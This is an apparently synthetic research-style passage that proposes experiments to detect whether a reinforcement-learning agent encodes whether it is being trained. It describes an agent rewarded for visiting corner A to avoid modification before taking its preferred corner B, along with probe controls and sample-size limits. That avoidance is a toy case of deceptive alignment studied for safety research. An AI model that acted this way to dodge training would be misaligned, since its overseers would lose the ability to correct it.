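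The two cues might be alike only in calling for safe play. To check this, the researchers could add a third cue that calls for safe play for a different reason, such as a stronger opponent. A probe that detects training should not respond to this third cue.

The agent would also need a reason to learn what the cues mean. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what happens within an episode, so an update afterward doesn't affect that reward. Researchers could turn Hubinger and colleagues' three-by-three grid into a real experiment. One program would modify the agent after each of the first two episodes, and a second would train it on its total reward over all five episodes. The agent should then learn to visit corner A twice, to avoid modification, before going to corner B.

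Even this agent might have learned only "go to A while the lamp is on". To test this, the researchers could use two update rules, each with its own cue. Visiting A would prevent modification under one rule and cause it under the other. They would leave some combinations of cues out of training. If the agent behaved correctly on these combinations, and changing its encoding of the rule changed its choice of corner as predicted, a habit would be a much less plausible explanation.

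An agent built in this way would also serve as a positive control within games. If probes could not find the encoding in that agent, failing to find one in an ordinary agent would be weak evidence that it is absent. Researchers would need to try linear and non-linear probes at several layers and times, and compare the results with those of a classifier trained on the raw inputs.

The number of test games also limits what a negative result can show. If a probe is right in 50 of 100 independent games, its true accuracy could still be as high as about 60 per cent. If it is right in 5,000 of 10,000, the upper limit is about 51 per cent. If the classifier on raw inputs reached 70 per cent in the larger test, while every probe stayed near 50 and the same methods worked on the control agent, that would be good evidence that the ordinary agent discards the information about whether an update will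 follow. It could still store constant facts about its training.
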